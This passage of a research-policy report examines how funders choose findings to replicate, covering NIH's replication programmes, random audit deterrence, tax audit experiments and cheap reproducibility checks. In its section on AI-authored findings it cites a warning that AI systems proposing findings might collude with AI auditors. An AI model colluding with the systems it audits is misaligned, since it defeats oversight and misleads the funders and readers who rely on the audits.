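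NIH also said that it would not publish a result without the investigator's consent. If 75% of the nominated studies replicated, and investigators agreed to publish every success but only one failure in four, the published replication rate would be 92%.

The advantage of self-nomination is that these applicants had to cooperate, whereas the cancer biology project abandoned many experiments partly because original researchers did not share data or materials. A laboratory about to start an expensive clinical trial may also have good reason to want an independent test first. But neither point justifies the veto on publication.

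Few researchers seem to have taken up the offer. NIH's *R3PEATS Program* slides (May 2026) list eight replication projects completed by one contract laboratory among the outcomes of NIH's earlier efforts. If all eight came from this initiative, they cost at most about $400,000 in total.

NIH has also tried rewarding replication work through its Replication Prize, which had one track for ideas and another for "exemplars". NIH (2026) announced the winners in May, chosen by a panel of judges from several disciplines. The prize may encourage more researchers to replicate, but the judges chose only among entrants, so it gives little guidance on which findings in the wider literature need checking.

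### The rise and fall of NIH's replication centres

In January 2026, NIH staff proposed a much larger programme, *R3PEATS*. Its first version would have cost $175 million over five years, including $100 million for centres that would repeat high-impact biomedical studies at several sites. Most of the rest would have paid for training and for research on how to measure and encourage replicability.

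NIH's institutes and outside researchers would have suggested targets, a steering committee of outside experts would have reviewed and ranked them, and the centres would have carried out the replications. NIH's examples of suitable targets included a high-profile result that doctors were about to test in patients and a case where preclinical and clinical results disagreed. These are sensible choices for settling claims, because somebody is about to act on the result or there is already a reason to doubt it.

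The proposal went to the Council of Councils, which advises NIH on programmes that cut across its institutes. The minutes of NIH's *Council of Councils Meeting* (2026) record several objections from January:

- Jennifer Manly thought the plan put too much weight on replication and too little on making original studies rigorous, for example through preregistration.
- Karen Johnston said that researchers fail to replicate studies because replication is costly and earns little academic credit, so more training would not help much.
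- Johnston also worried that only select groups would be invited to have their work replicated, which would do little for researchers early in their careers.
- Both wanted to know what NIH had learned from its earlier programmes.

In worrying about select groups, Johnston treats replication as a benefit that NIH might distribute unfairly. In most debate about replication, people assume that researchers would rather avoid it. Both can be true, because a successful replication by a national centre would help a young researcher's career and a failed one could damage it.

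The chair concluded that the proposal was not ready for a vote. NIH returned in May with a revised version that cost $161.7 million. It included four replication centres, which would share $74.4 million, and small awards for researchers elsewhere who wanted to replicate an important study and then extend it. The steering committee would judge proposed replications on feasibility and potential for high or broad impact.

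Those criteria cover value and, to some extent, cost, but not uncertainty. A committee that followed them literally could choose an important, easily repeated finding that nobody doubts. The programme's grantees would also have nominated the committee's members, subject to NIH's approval, so the centres could have influenced who decided which replications they would be paid to do.

The council was still not satisfied. *NIH Council of Councils Holds Spring Meeting* (2026), from FABBS, a federation of behavioural and brain science societies, reports that members feared the plan would concentrate replication in a few institutions and make NIH the judge of which findings were strong or weak. FASEB's *Washington Update* reports that the council voted to defer the proposal until NIH had refined it. NIH scheduled a vote on a third version for 10 September, and its director, Jay Bhattacharya, announced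 the programme later that month.

By then the replication centres had gone. Reason's *The NIH plan to strengthen ‘replication and reproducibility’ will not check anything* (2026), a critical article by Aaron Brown, breaks down the new budget of $174 million:

| Part of the programme | Five-year budget ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Multi-team triangulation | 45.00 |
| Network and community | 44.75 |
| Grassroots rigor projects | 42.40 |
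| Rigor scholar awards | 38.25 |
| NIH staff and workshops | 3.75 |

Brown says that NIH has earmarked no money for replicating published findings. At the end of 2026, the programme has money for improving research practice but no dedicated fund for checking a chosen list of findings. Some replication may still happen. Triangulation usually means approaching one question with several different methods, which can include conceptual replications, and researchers may propose direct replications under other headings.

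Brown blames the council, most of whose members are researchers of the kind NIH funds. He says NIH asked its grantees whether it should check their work and they said no. Seven of the nine outside members at the January meeting did work at universities or a cancer institute. The May minutes, which he quotes, also record worries that a small group would choose the targets and that replications would reopen established science and discourage innovation. However, the January minutes show that members also had objections unrelated to protecting their own findings. They thought the plan was vague and wanted more attention to the quality of original studies. McElreath and Smaldino's model lends some support to the second objection, since it shows that raising the quality of original research can improve a literature more than replication does.

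NIH had a fairly simple way to address the complaint that a small group would choose the targets. It could have published its eligibility rules and drawn some targets at random, so that nobody could accuse the committee of singling out particular researchers. This would not have satisfied members who objected to reopening established findings at all.

The programme will cost about $35 million a year, or 0.07% of NIH's annual budget of $47.2 billion. IFP estimates that NIH should spend about 1.4% of its budget on replication, which would be roughly $660 million a year. Brown calculates that $174 million could buy a few thousand replications at $50,000 each. That price is probably too low for biomedical research, where IFP puts the cost at about $75,000. At $75,000 each, the $74.4 million planned for the centres in May would have paid for at most about 1,000 single-laboratory replications,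 or 330 if three laboratories repeated each study. The centres would also have had other work to pay for.

### Choosing by rule

The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, funded by the private Serrapilheira Institute, selected experiments by laboratory method rather than by nomination. Its organisers chose three methods that were common in Brazil and that many of the country's laboratories could carry out: a test of whether cells are alive, a way of measuring gene activity, and a maze used to study anxiety in rodents. They then sampled experiments that used these methods from Brazilian biomedical papers, regardless of how famous the papers were, and aimed to have three laboratories repeat each experiment.

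Choosing by method made the project practical because a laboratory that runs the maze test every week can repeat almost any experiment that uses it. The organisers could therefore recruit laboratories first and assign the experiments afterwards, whereas SCORE had to find a willing team for each paper.

The Brazilian results appeared in a 2025 preprint. The project obtained usable replications of 47 experiments, and between 15% and 45% of them succeeded, depending on which of five criteria the organisers applied. The 45% figure is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way. The experiments covered only three methods, so the results can't represent Brazilian biomedicine as a whole. Few of the individual results are likely to matter much outside the original laboratories, because the organisers weren't looking for influential claims.

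The Institute for Replication, founded by the economist Abel Brodeur, chooses papers by journal. It aims to cover new empirical papers in a set of leading economics and political science journals, and recruits researchers to check them, often at one-day events called replication games. Most of this work consists of reproductions and robustness checks, which take few enough resources to make wide coverage of a journal realistic. That would be impossible if each check required new data.

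Covering a whole journal means nobody has to judge which papers look suspicious or important. In practice, some selection still happens, because volunteers prefer papers they understand, and papers with confidential data are harder to check. The institute could limit this by assigning papers at random to people with suitable skills.

### How the route affects the results

The same field can produce different replication rates depending on how findings are chosen. Suppose that half of a field's findings are solid, with an 80% chance of replicating, and half are shaky, with a 30% chance. Choosing at random would give an average replication rate of 55%. If researchers nominate their own findings and nine in ten of those are solid, the average would be 75%. If replicators propose the findings and three-quarters of those are shaky, it would be about 43%.

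| Route | Main examples | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| Self-nomination | NIH's 2024 initiative | Towards findings whose authors are confident and cooperative |
| Proposals by replicators | Dutch grants | Towards findings that applicants doubt or find interesting, and have the skills to repeat |
| Expert panels | NIH's proposed replication centres | Towards famous findings and the panel's own fields |
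| Rule-based draws | Brazilian initiative | Towards whatever the rule covers, with many little-used findings |

Whether an expert panel will bias the measured replication rate up or down is hard to predict. If heavily cited findings in a field replicate less often, a panel that selects for impact will lower the rate. If it also requires feasibility, it may favour well-documented studies and raise the rate. Panels can also avoid findings whose failure to replicate would embarrass powerful colleagues, and outsiders would struggle to detect this because panels seldom explain why they left a finding out.

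Proposals by replicators seem the best of the four starting points for settling claims, because applicants have a reason to look for doubtful findings and the expertise to run the study. A funder can correct some of the faults of relying on proposals by commissioning replications of important findings that nobody has proposed to replicate. It could also draw lots among the highly rated proposals when it can afford only a few. That would stop tiny differences in score from deciding the outcome, but the funded studies would still reflect what applicants chose to propose. Only a rule-based draw of findings gives a usable estimate of how reliable a field is.

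No funder appears to have chosen its targets with a replication value formula. NWO asked applicants to argue in words for a study's importance, and NIH planned to rely on merit review. The cancer biology project came closer when it ranked papers by citations and online attention, but the ranking did not measure uncertainty. Funders have had some reason not to use a formula, since RVCn, one such formula, still needs validation. A formula would also have saved NWO little work, because reviewers can read 90 proposals.

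A funder can also choose without a formula when it knows what decision depends on a finding. De Bruïne and her co-authors recall that the drug company Amgen examined 53 breakthrough papers because it was considering projects based on them, and only six held up. Amgen picked papers it hoped to use, so the result is weak evidence about biomedical research in general, but each check helped the company decide whether to invest in a project.

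## Would random audits deter unreliable research?

Funders have mostly chosen replications for what they could learn from the results. A random audit can also improve findings that nobody checks, if researchers take more care because their own work might be selected.

### The deterrence condition

The economics of crime, which Gary Becker developed in the 1960s, assumes that people break a rule when the gain exceeds the penalty they expect. If a is the chance of an audit, P the penalty and G the gain from cutting corners, an audit deters when

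$$a \times P > G$$

With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 20, any audit rate above 5% would be enough. But this assumes that careless work always fails an audit and careful work never does. Suppose that careless work fails 80% of replications and careful work fails 10%. Being careful then lowers an author's risk of a penalty without removing it, and the condition becomes

$$a \times P \times (f_{\text{careless}} - f_{\text{careful}}) > G$$

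The audit rate now has to exceed 1 / (20 × 0.7), or 7.1%. At that rate, a careless author expects to lose 1.14 times the gain from cutting corners, and a careful author 0.14 times. If the policy works and everybody becomes careful, the funder will penalise only careful authors. In a field with 2,000 findings, it would replicate 143 and penalise about 14 people who had done nothing wrong. If it could afford only 20 replications, the audit rate would be 1% and the penalty would have to be 143 times the gain.

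A 10% failure rate for careful work is also optimistic, because it assumes that careful authors publish only true findings. If 36% of their findings are false, as in the example at the start of the report, about 41% would fail a replication with 90% power. If careless work still failed 80% of the time, the audit rate would have to be 12.7%, and careful authors would expect to lose slightly more than they could gain by cutting corners. Some would presumably move to safer questions or give up research. *Publication Design with Incentives in Mind* (2025) includes this effect in a model of journals, which cannot fine authors or offer them anything better than certain publication. A planner who ignored how higher costs reduce the supply of research would demand too much proof of honesty.

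### What would a fair penalty be?

One way to protect careful authors is to penalise only findings that fail twice. If the two failures are independent, careful work fails both replications 1% of the time and careless work 64%. The required audit rate rises only to 7.9%, and a careful author's expected loss falls from 0.14 to 0.016. The extra cost is modest because only findings that fail the first replication need a second. But this helps only when the first replication was wrong. If a careful author published a fluke, the second replication will probably fail as well, and further replications cannot show whether she was unlucky or careless.

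An auditor can tell the difference only by looking at how she did the work, such as whether she reported the outcome she had planned to measure and whether the raw data match the paper. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this when it inspects clinical trial sites, comparing the reported data with patients' records. It can bar an investigator from later trials for serious violations, but not because the drug didn't work. The FDA picks many sites because they matter to a drug application or because somebody complained, so the violations it finds are weak evidence of whether inspections make other sites more careful.

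*Improving quality of preclinical academic research through auditing* argues for similar checks in university laboratories. Any laboratory can claim that it assigns animals to groups at random and hides the groups from whoever measures the results, but other scientists need a way to verify that claim.

Auditors who look for misconduct also make mistakes. *Data-NoMAD* (2025) warns that searching data for signs of fraud can lead to accusations against honest researchers, and that publicised cases teach others how to avoid detection. Critics of a 2014 paper by LaCour and Green noticed that its survey scores did not cluster at 0, 50 and 100 as real answers do. Anyone who has read about the case can now invent scores with those clusters. Inventing data whose result will replicate is much harder, because the fabricator has to guess the right answer.

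### A simulation of laboratory audits

*Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research* (Barnett, Zardo and Graves, 2018) simulated how auditing laboratories' conduct might affect research. It started from the model in *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016), where laboratories that put less effort into each study publish more papers and more false positives. Productive laboratories are more likely to have "child" laboratories that copy their habits, so carelessness spreads even if nobody intends to cheat. Smaldino and McElreath had found that replicating random papers and severely punishing failures did not stop the decline in research quality. Barnett and colleagues explain that removing a few bad laboratories leaves many others that the system still rewards.

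Their own audits examine a laboratory's whole record. Every so often, auditors pick one of the simulated laboratories that have published at least 50 papers, and close it if its false-positive rate is in the worst third. Audited laboratories, along with their "parents" and "children", then put more effort into their studies. Without audits, almost every run ended in a spiral in which the false-positive rate rose from 5% to 67%. Auditing 1.94% of papers prevented this in 95% of runs. Auditing 1.35% of papers gave these results:

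| Assumption | Runs that avoided the spiral |
|---|---|
| Main version | 71% |
| Auditors close no laboratories | 90% |
| Audited laboratories and their relatives improve only slightly | 100% |
| They improve twice as much as in the main version | 9% |
| They do not improve at all | 0.4% |
| Laboratories start with a false-positive rate of 7% | 0% |

The audits work almost entirely because the model assumes that laboratories respond to them. If they don't, closing the worst ones has almost no effect. The simulation therefore shows how much a response would help, but provides no evidence that real researchers would respond. Large improvements backfire because careful laboratories publish less and lose out to careless competitors.

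In the last row, a starting rate of 7% instead of 5% is enough to make this level of auditing useless, and the rate in some real fields may be well above 7%. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that real science may need far more audits than they simulated.

One paper estimates that auditing 1.94% of NIH-funded papers, or 1,824 papers, would cost $15.9 million a year. That figure seems too high because of a calculation error. The paper assumes that an auditor takes a month to examine ten papers, but its total matches a month for each paper. At the stated speed, the audits would cost about $1.6 million a year. Either amount is far less than the cost of replicating the same papers, because auditors would not repeat any experiments.

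Auditors often can't tell which findings are false, so Barnett and colleagues also simulated audits that count visible mistakes, such as reporting a different outcome from the one planned. Those audits reduced false positives from 30.2 to 12.3 per 100 papers on average, but results varied so much between runs that the ranges for the two figures overlap.

### Replicating a fixed share of all papers

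Stewart and Plotkin are more hopeful about replication in *The natural selection of good science* (2020). In their version of the model, laboratories can put effort into choosing better hypotheses. A laboratory that cuts this effort tests weaker ideas, gets fewer positive results and publishes less, so careful work can survive competition. Careless work can also persist, and a field may settle into either state depending on where it starts.

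When an outside agency in the model replicates a fixed share of published studies, laboratories drift towards careful work from a wider range of starting points. The effect is stronger when the agency replicates a larger share, and weaker when there are more published papers per laboratory. But if laboratories cannot improve their hypotheses through effort, replication alone does not prevent the decline.

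The agency matters because laboratories left to themselves do little replication. In the mathematical version of the model they eventually stop, and in simulations they settle at a low rate. But the penalties in Stewart and Plotkin's replication examples are extreme. A laboratory whose result fails to replicate loses 100 times what it gains from publishing a new result, and a funder seems unlikely to impose that on an author who may just have been unlucky.

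### What happened when auditors checked roads and tax returns

Evidence on how people respond to audits has to come from outside science. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, ran an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Before construction began, officials in randomly chosen villages learned that government auditors would definitely check their project. In the other villages, the chance of an audit was about 4%. Engineers later dug samples from the roads to estimate their actual cost.

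The threat of a certain audit reduced the share of spending that the engineers could not account for from 27.7% to 19.2%, a drop of less than a third. Auditors found violations in 90% of the villages they visited, but most were procedural, and there was seldom enough evidence to prosecute anyone. The main punishment was that auditors read their findings aloud at a village meeting. Officials facing an audit also gave more project jobs to their relatives, possibly because this was harder to penalise. Researchers who expect auditors to check their code might similarly take less care over data collection.

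Olken estimates a net benefit of about $245 per village. He suggests auditing a quarter or half of the projects might achieve most of the reduction at much lower cost.

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2010), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, tested letters telling randomly chosen groups of Danish taxpayers that their chance of an audit was zero, 50% or 100%. People reported more income when the stated chance was higher, as the deterrence condition predicts. Both experiments used much higher audit rates than a replication funder could afford, so they don't show what a 1% or 7% chance would do.

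The Danish study also suggests that third-party reporting could be an alternative to raising the audit rate. NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* found that taxpayers hid less than 1% of income that somebody else also reported to the authorities, and about 37% of income that only they reported. The closest equivalent in research would be for an instrument or survey company to send raw data straight to an independent archive, so that the author could not quietly change them.

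Most other tax studies look at people who have already been audited. Advani, Elming and Shaw (2019), in *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits*, studied more than 53,000 random audits in Britain. Audited taxpayers reported more tax for at least five years, and this extra tax was 1.5 times what the audits themselves recovered. Only people whose returns had contained errors changed their behaviour. Advani and colleagues think this was mainly because the tax authority had learned these people's true income, which made later lies easier to spot. This mechanism would not carry over well to research, because replicating one finding reveals little about whether the author's next finding is true.

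Christiansen (2024), in *Tax Audits*, used auditors' judgements to separate honest mistakes from deliberate evasion in 17,000 random Danish audits. Over five years, people who had made honest mistakes paid extra tax worth 340% of the original correction, while deliberate evaders hardly changed. If researchers are similar, an audit may help someone who misunderstood a statistical method but do little to reform someone who invents data. Barnett and colleagues' assumption that audited laboratories improve is therefore more plausible for researchers who make honest mistakes.

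A check that people don't take seriously can backfire. *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025) compared audited Americans with similar people who had not been audited. After a prompt face-to-face audit, which cost an average of $6,418, self-employed taxpayers reported about 42% more tax over the next two years. After a prompt audit by letter, which cost $564, they reported 3% less in the first year and 6% less in the second. Many people who receive these letters do not realise they have been audited. But letters sent later in the cycle raised reported tax by 26% in the following year, and Beer and colleagues cannot explain the difference. The audits were not random, so unmeasured differences between the groups may have affected the results.

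### Do announced code checks improve submissions?

Some journals run authors' code before they publish a paper. We cannot tell from the published papers whether authors prepare better work when they expect this check. The journal makes authors correct any errors it finds, so the published papers would contain fewer errors even if authors took no extra care. A fair test would measure how first submissions changed after a journal announced the check, and compare that with the change at similar journals that did not introduce one. Even then, submissions might have improved because some careless authors sent their papers elsewhere.

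*Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) models an author who has altered her results and weighs the value of publication against the sanction if she is caught. Manual checks may miss the alteration, so the paper proposes running the analysis in a protected part of a processor, which would certify that the code produced the reported numbers. That would raise the chance of detecting altered results from a low level to nearly 100%. However, the certificate covers only the computation, so someone who fabricated the data before running the code would still pass.

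### Drawing by lot or by risk

Auditors will find more problems per audit if they check the most suspicious papers than if they choose papers at random, but authors whose papers look safe can then cut corners with little risk of being caught.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues for lotteries on these grounds. It proposes that journals and funders randomly select accepted papers and funded projects, check whether the promised code and data hold up, and publish the overall results. Because selection doesn't depend on controversy, an author can't escape an audit by avoiding attention. Journals could still make certain kinds of claim more likely to be selected.

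The best reason to audit some authors at higher odds than others is that they have more to gain from cutting corners. Suppose that 200 of 2,000 papers appear in prestigious journals, where cutting corners gains an author 3 instead of 1. With the same penalty and failure rates as before, deterrence would require auditing 21.4% of those papers and 7.1% of the others, or about 171 papers in total. If the funder gave every paper the same odds, it would have to replicate 429 to deter authors in prestigious journals. It could still estimate the field's replication rate with unequal odds, because the odds are known.

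The British tax authority runs both random and targeted audits. The random audits ensure that every taxpayer filing a return faces some risk, and show which features of a return predict errors. The authority does not tell people which kind they are getting. A research funder could do the same, so that colleagues would not treat an audit as a sign of suspicion.

### When the author is an AI system

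An AI system has no career to lose, so the penalty has to fall on its developer or user. Existing penalties may not be large enough to deter someone who can produce findings in bulk. Suppose a user submits 100 careless findings at once, each worth 1 to her, and the worst penalty is a ban, from which she loses 20. With a 7.1% audit rate, at least one finding will almost certainly fail an audit, but she still gains 100 and loses only 20.

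The penalty therefore has to grow with the number of findings. A journal could reject the whole batch, or require a deposit for each finding and keep it if a replication fails. With a deposit of 20, a careful user who submits 100 findings would deposit 2,000 and expect to lose about 14 of it. Large companies could afford that more easily than a student.

*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes paying for replications of AI-made findings through bounties for AI auditors and through escrows, in which a third party holds money until somebody has checked the work. It warns that the AI systems that propose findings might collude with those that audit them. Olken raised a similar concern about human auditors, who may become easier to bribe when they deal with the same officials repeatedly, and suggested rotating them. Rotation would help less if all the AI auditors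 ran on the same model, since they might overlook the same errors without colluding.

Charging the developer makes bad luck matter less, because the charge can be based on many findings. If one system produces 1,000 findings, auditing 7.1% of them gives about 71 results. If the system's true failure rate is 10%, the rate found in the audits would usually be within about 7 percentage points of that, so nobody would have to punish the developer for a single failure. The developer can also change how the system works for every user.

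But a developer doesn't control everything users do. A user could have a reliable system test 50 false hypotheses, get two or three positive results by chance, and submit only those. The developer should not be held responsible for that. An auditor could detect it by comparing the failure rates of people who use the same system, or by requiring a complete log of the tests each user ran. The user would then be responsible for failures well above the system's usual rate, and the developer for the usual rate.

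## Should cheap checks come before replication?

Checking a paper for arithmetic mistakes costs less than replicating it. Nuijten (2019), in *Checking Robustness in 4 Steps*, proposes starting with the cheapest checks to minimize waste. Researchers would first check whether the reported statistics agree with one another, then repeat the original analysis on the original data, then try other reasonable analyses, and only then collect new data. A funder could apply the same order to a long list of candidates, perhaps after a first filter based on forecasts. Whether this improves its choice of replications depends on how well the cheap checks identify false claims.

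### Five kinds of check

A reproduction can reuse the original code or start again from the written methods. Treating these as separate checks gives five tiers:

| Check | What it needs | Rough cost | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical consistency check | The paper's text | Almost nothing | Impossible averages, p-values that don't fit the test statistics | Bad data, poor design, flukes |
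| Code rerun | Data and code | Minutes if the files work, weeks if they don't | Misreported numbers, missing files or steps | Bugs in the code, which it repeats |
| Robustness check | Data | Tens of dollars with AI agents | Conclusions that depend on one choice of analysis | Bad data, chance patterns in the sample |
| Reimplementation | Written methods, usually the data | Up to hundreds of hours by hand | Bugs, undescribed steps | Bad data, chance patterns in the sample |
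| Replication | New data | About $75,000 in biomedicine, by IFP's estimate | Flukes, invented results | Design flaws that it copies |

Consistency checks need only simple arithmetic. If 28 people answer a question with whole numbers, their average can be 3.18 or 3.21 but not 3.19, because no whole-number total divided by 28 rounds to 3.19. The GRIM test checks for impossible averages like this, and a program called statcheck recalculates p-values from the reported test statistics. FORRT suggests using such tools to judge how uncertain a finding is.

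The crystal experiment shows why a code rerun and a reimplementation can disagree. If the class's spreadsheet leaves out one jar, a pupil who reopens it will get the same wrong average, but one who calculates the average from the notebook and the written method will probably notice the error.

Reproducing a paper by hand can take a long time. Kenall, Edmunds and colleagues (2015) report in *Better reporting for better research* that Phil Bourne needed 280 hours to reproduce a computational biology paper, even though it came from his own laboratory. Artner (2020) found that successful reproductions in psychology often required tedious trial and error. *PaperRepro* (2026), which presents an AI system for this work, mentions a project that needed 347 researchers to reproduce 110 social science papers.

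AI agents have made some of these checks much cheaper. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) used them to run robustness checks on ten papers, at a median cost of $56 and about three hours of computing time per paper. But AI has also made studies cheaper to produce. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) describes a system that produces a study from existing data for $0.80 to $1.50. At those prices, a robustness check would cost roughly 40 to 70 times as much as the study, though the two systems do different work. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) warns that claims may outpace anyone's ability to evaluate them if the cost of producing them falls faster than the cost of checking them.

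It is less clear how reliably agents find errors. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested them on 221 tasks from 54 papers, but included only results that people had already reproduced exactly, three times in a row. That is a fair test of whether agents can reproduce sound results, but researchers would also have to include papers with known errors to learn how often agents notice wrong results.

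### What SCORE found

SCORE tested reproducibility and robustness as well as replicability. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) report the reproducibility part in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences*. They looked for the data behind 600 papers, and the original authors had made it available for only 24%. For some of the others, the team rebuilt the dataset from public sources such as census records.

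According to the Center for Open Science, 74% of the 143 papers tested reproduced at least approximately and 54% precisely. "Approximately" meant that effects came within 15% of the published figures and p-values within 0.05. Success depended heavily on what the authors had shared:

| Materials | At least approximately reproduced | Precisely reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Original data and code | 91% | 77% |
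| Original data only | 73% | 43% |
| Data rebuilt from public sources | 38% | 11% |

The middle row comes from the accepted manuscript, which counted 145 papers and gives slightly different totals.

Many of the failures in the bottom row may have come from the checking itself. Miske and colleagues explain that a reproduction can fail because the rebuilt data differ from the original, the software has changed or the analyst made a mistake. A successful reproduction is also limited evidence, since a precisely reported result can still come from a biased design or selective reporting. The tested papers were not a random sample either, because most had authors who shared their data. The team confirmed the results of only about 17.5% of the 600 papers if those that nobody could test are counted as unverified.

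More papers will probably be checkable in future, because more journals now require authors to share data. The share of SCORE's 62 journals with this requirement rose from 27% in 2018 to 52% by mid-2025. Data were available for only 16% of the papers from journals with no sharing or checking policy, compared with at least 66% under each type of policy that required sharing.

To test robustness, at least five analysts independently reanalysed the data from each of 100 papers. Only 34% of the reanalyses came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original effect, and 57% came within 0.2. But 74% reached the same conclusion as the original paper, while 24% found no effect or were inconclusive and 2% found the opposite effect.

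The 34% figure makes the findings look more fragile than they are, because two sensible analyses can easily differ by more than 0.05 standard deviations without either being wrong. The 24% of reanalyses that found no clear effect are more relevant to most replication decisions. Even those do not prove an error, because, as *When AI Analysts Disagree* points out, a result that changes with the analysis is not necessarily flawed.

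### Do the cheap checks predict replication?

In *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) found that the three correlations among SCORE's measures of reproducibility, robustness and replicability were 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23. The correlation between reproducibility and robustness is probably inaccurate, because the project chose papers for robustness testing partly according to whether they had reproduced. Other possible signs of credibility were even less informative, and their median absolute correlation with the three measures was 0.08.

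Even a correlation of 0.30 between passing a cheap check and replicating is of limited use for choosing what to replicate. If half of all claims passed the check and half replicated, 65% of the claims that passed would replicate, as would 35% of those that failed the check.

Comparing disciplines also suggests that the checks detect different problems. In SCORE, education had the highest estimated replicability (63%) and the lowest estimated reproducibility (25%), while economics had the lowest replicability (43%) and nearly the highest reproducibility (70%). Both estimates for education are very uncertain. Still, the pattern is plausible, because good records and shared code make a result easier to reproduce but no less likely to be a fluke.

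### How much does a pass tell us?

Suppose that 400 of 1,000 claims are false, and that a cheap check flags 30% of the false claims and 2% of the true ones. The check flags 120 false claims and 12 true ones, so 91% of the flagged claims are false. Of the 868 claims that pass, 280 are false, so passing lowers the chance that a claim is false only from 40% to 32%.

A second check with the same detection rates would lower it to 25%, but only if it caught different errors from the first. If both looked for misreported numbers, the second might add almost nothing. A funder should therefore act more readily on a failed check than on a passed one, and should not treat a clean reproduction as a substitute for replication.

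The 30% and 2% are invented. To measure the real figures, a funder would have to replicate some claims that passed the checks and some that failed.

### When is a check worth its cost?

A check saves money when it stops a claim that the funder would otherwise have replicated, and does harm when that claim is true. Let F be the share of claims that it flags and T the share that are both flagged and true. If a replication costs R, stopping a true claim loses L, and the check itself costs c per claim, the check pays when

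$$F \times R - T \times L > c$$

In the example, F is 13.2% and T is 1.2%. If a replication costs $75,000, the check saves $9,900 per claim. IFP's figure of $300,000 for the cost of a new biomedical paper is a reasonable estimate of the loss when research on a true claim is wasted. That makes the expected loss $3,600 per claim, so the check is worth up to $6,300. An AI-run check costing $56 would easily pay for itself, but one that took 280 hours of a researcher's time at $50 an hour would not.

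Even a free check can do more harm than good if it flags too many true claims. If the check flagged 15% of true claims instead of 2%, it would save $15,750 per claim in replications but lose $27,000 in good research. A funder could avoid most of that loss by having someone investigate each flag before dropping the claim.

The formula assumes that the funder would otherwise replicate every claim. A funder that can afford only 20 replications can rank the claims and check them from the top until 20 pass. That would take about 23 checks, which at $56 each would cost about $1,300, compared with $1.5 million for the replications. Checking all 1,000 claims would cost $56,000, less than one replication, and expose 120 false claims if the assumed rates were right. That would help correct the literature and might deter careless reporting, even if it hardly changed which claims the funder replicated.

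A funder that wants to estimate the field's replication rate still has to replicate some of the flagged claims and weight their results.

### Should a failed check move a claim up the queue?

Signs of error in a finding can reasonably count for or against replicating it. FORRT treats them as a source of uncertainty, which usually makes a replication more valuable. *Verify original results through reanalysis before replicating*, a commentary on the paper by Zwaan and his co-authors, argues that a result that appears wrong and cannot be reproduced offers little evidence, so there is less need to replicate it.

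The answer depends on how plausible the claim was before the original study. If the error makes the study worthless as evidence, the probability that the claim is true returns to the base rate. The table shows the expected gain from one replication with 90% power and a 5% false-positive rate, as a multiple of the claim's value V:

| Base rate | Chance the claim is true before the failed check | After it | Gain from a replication before the failed check | After it |
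|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 10% | 0.56V | 0.09V |
| 50% | 94% | 50% | 0 | 0.85V |

If the base rate is 10%, a claim that fails the check is so unlikely to be true that it is hardly worth testing, but at a base rate of 50%, a fairly secure claim becomes an excellent one to replicate once it fails. The commentary's advice is therefore sound for surprising claims, but not for claims that were already plausible before the study.

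Before applying this rule, the funder should find out why the check failed. A missing file or an outdated software package is no reason to doubt a claim, and the authors should have a fixed time to repair it. If the error is real but does not affect the conclusion, they can correct the paper and the claim keeps its place in the queue. If the error invalidates the evidence, the funder should consider replicating the claim if it is plausible. If it is implausible, the funder should remove it from the queue and publish the reason, though it may still have to replicate the claim if doctors or officials continue to rely on it. FORRT gives the extreme example of a study retracted for invented data. Reanalysing those data would be pointless, but a replication with new data could still test the hypothesis.

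A claim that fails a robustness check usually still has some evidence behind it. If it holds under some reasonable analyses but not others, it is often in real doubt and should get higher priority for replication. The replicators should then choose their analysis before they collect data, so that their result is not open to the same dispute.

Most SCORE papers could not enter this process because their authors had not shared data. Miske and colleagues stress that missing data do not show that a result is wrong. But a funder that treated these papers as if they had passed would reward authors for withholding data. In the 1,000-claim example, a claim that nobody could check has a 60% chance of being true, and replicating it would gain 0.64V. A claim that passed has a 68% chance, and replicating it would gain 0.48V. If the two claims have equal value, the funder should replicate the unchecked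 one first. This also gives authors who want to avoid a replication a reason to share their data.

### Rerunning a program or implementing the idea again

The choice between a rerun and a reimplementation also arises when AI agents do machine-learning research. An agent proposes an idea, writes a program to try it and keeps the idea if the program scores well. Someone who doubts the score can rerun the program with a new random seed, the number that determines the program's random choices, or have an agent write a new program from the description of the idea.

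In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compared these options on 31 tasks in which a program sorts table rows into categories. They wrote down each idea, such as stopping training early, and had AI agents implement it repeatedly, some under tight limits and others in freer coding sessions, for 3,048 attempts in all. In the main follow-up experiment, programs for the same idea typically differed in accuracy by about one percentage point. New seeds mattered less, since 69% to 83% of the programs that completed all their runs had the same accuracy with all three seeds.

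If an implementation costs c times as much as a run with one seed, the most precise estimate for a fixed budget comes from using

$$K^* = \frac{\sigma_R}{\sigma_M}\sqrt{c}$$

seeds per program, where σ_R is the standard deviation between seeds and σ_M the standard deviation between programs. In practice K has to be a whole number. A second seed becomes worthwhile when c exceeds about 13 for the restricted agents and 9.5 for the freer ones. Measured by time, the actual ratios were only 2.6 and 3.7, so it was better to write more programs and run each with one seed. For the restricted agents, this gives about 16% less variance than two seeds per program at the same cost.

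Selection can also exaggerate an idea's merit. When the researchers chose ideas by the average score of five programs and kept the best program, that program beat the baseline in the final test by 0.48 points for the restricted agents and 0.80 for the freer ones. Fresh implementations of the same ideas beat the baseline by only 0.10 and 0.35 points. This is regression to the mean again, although a few tasks account for much of the difference. In the typical task, the difference was about 0.03 points or less.

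However, averaging five programs instead of relying on one made no statistically significant difference to how good the chosen ideas were. The experiment was also narrow, with only four types of idea in its main follow-up, and it used AI judges to decide whether each program followed its description.

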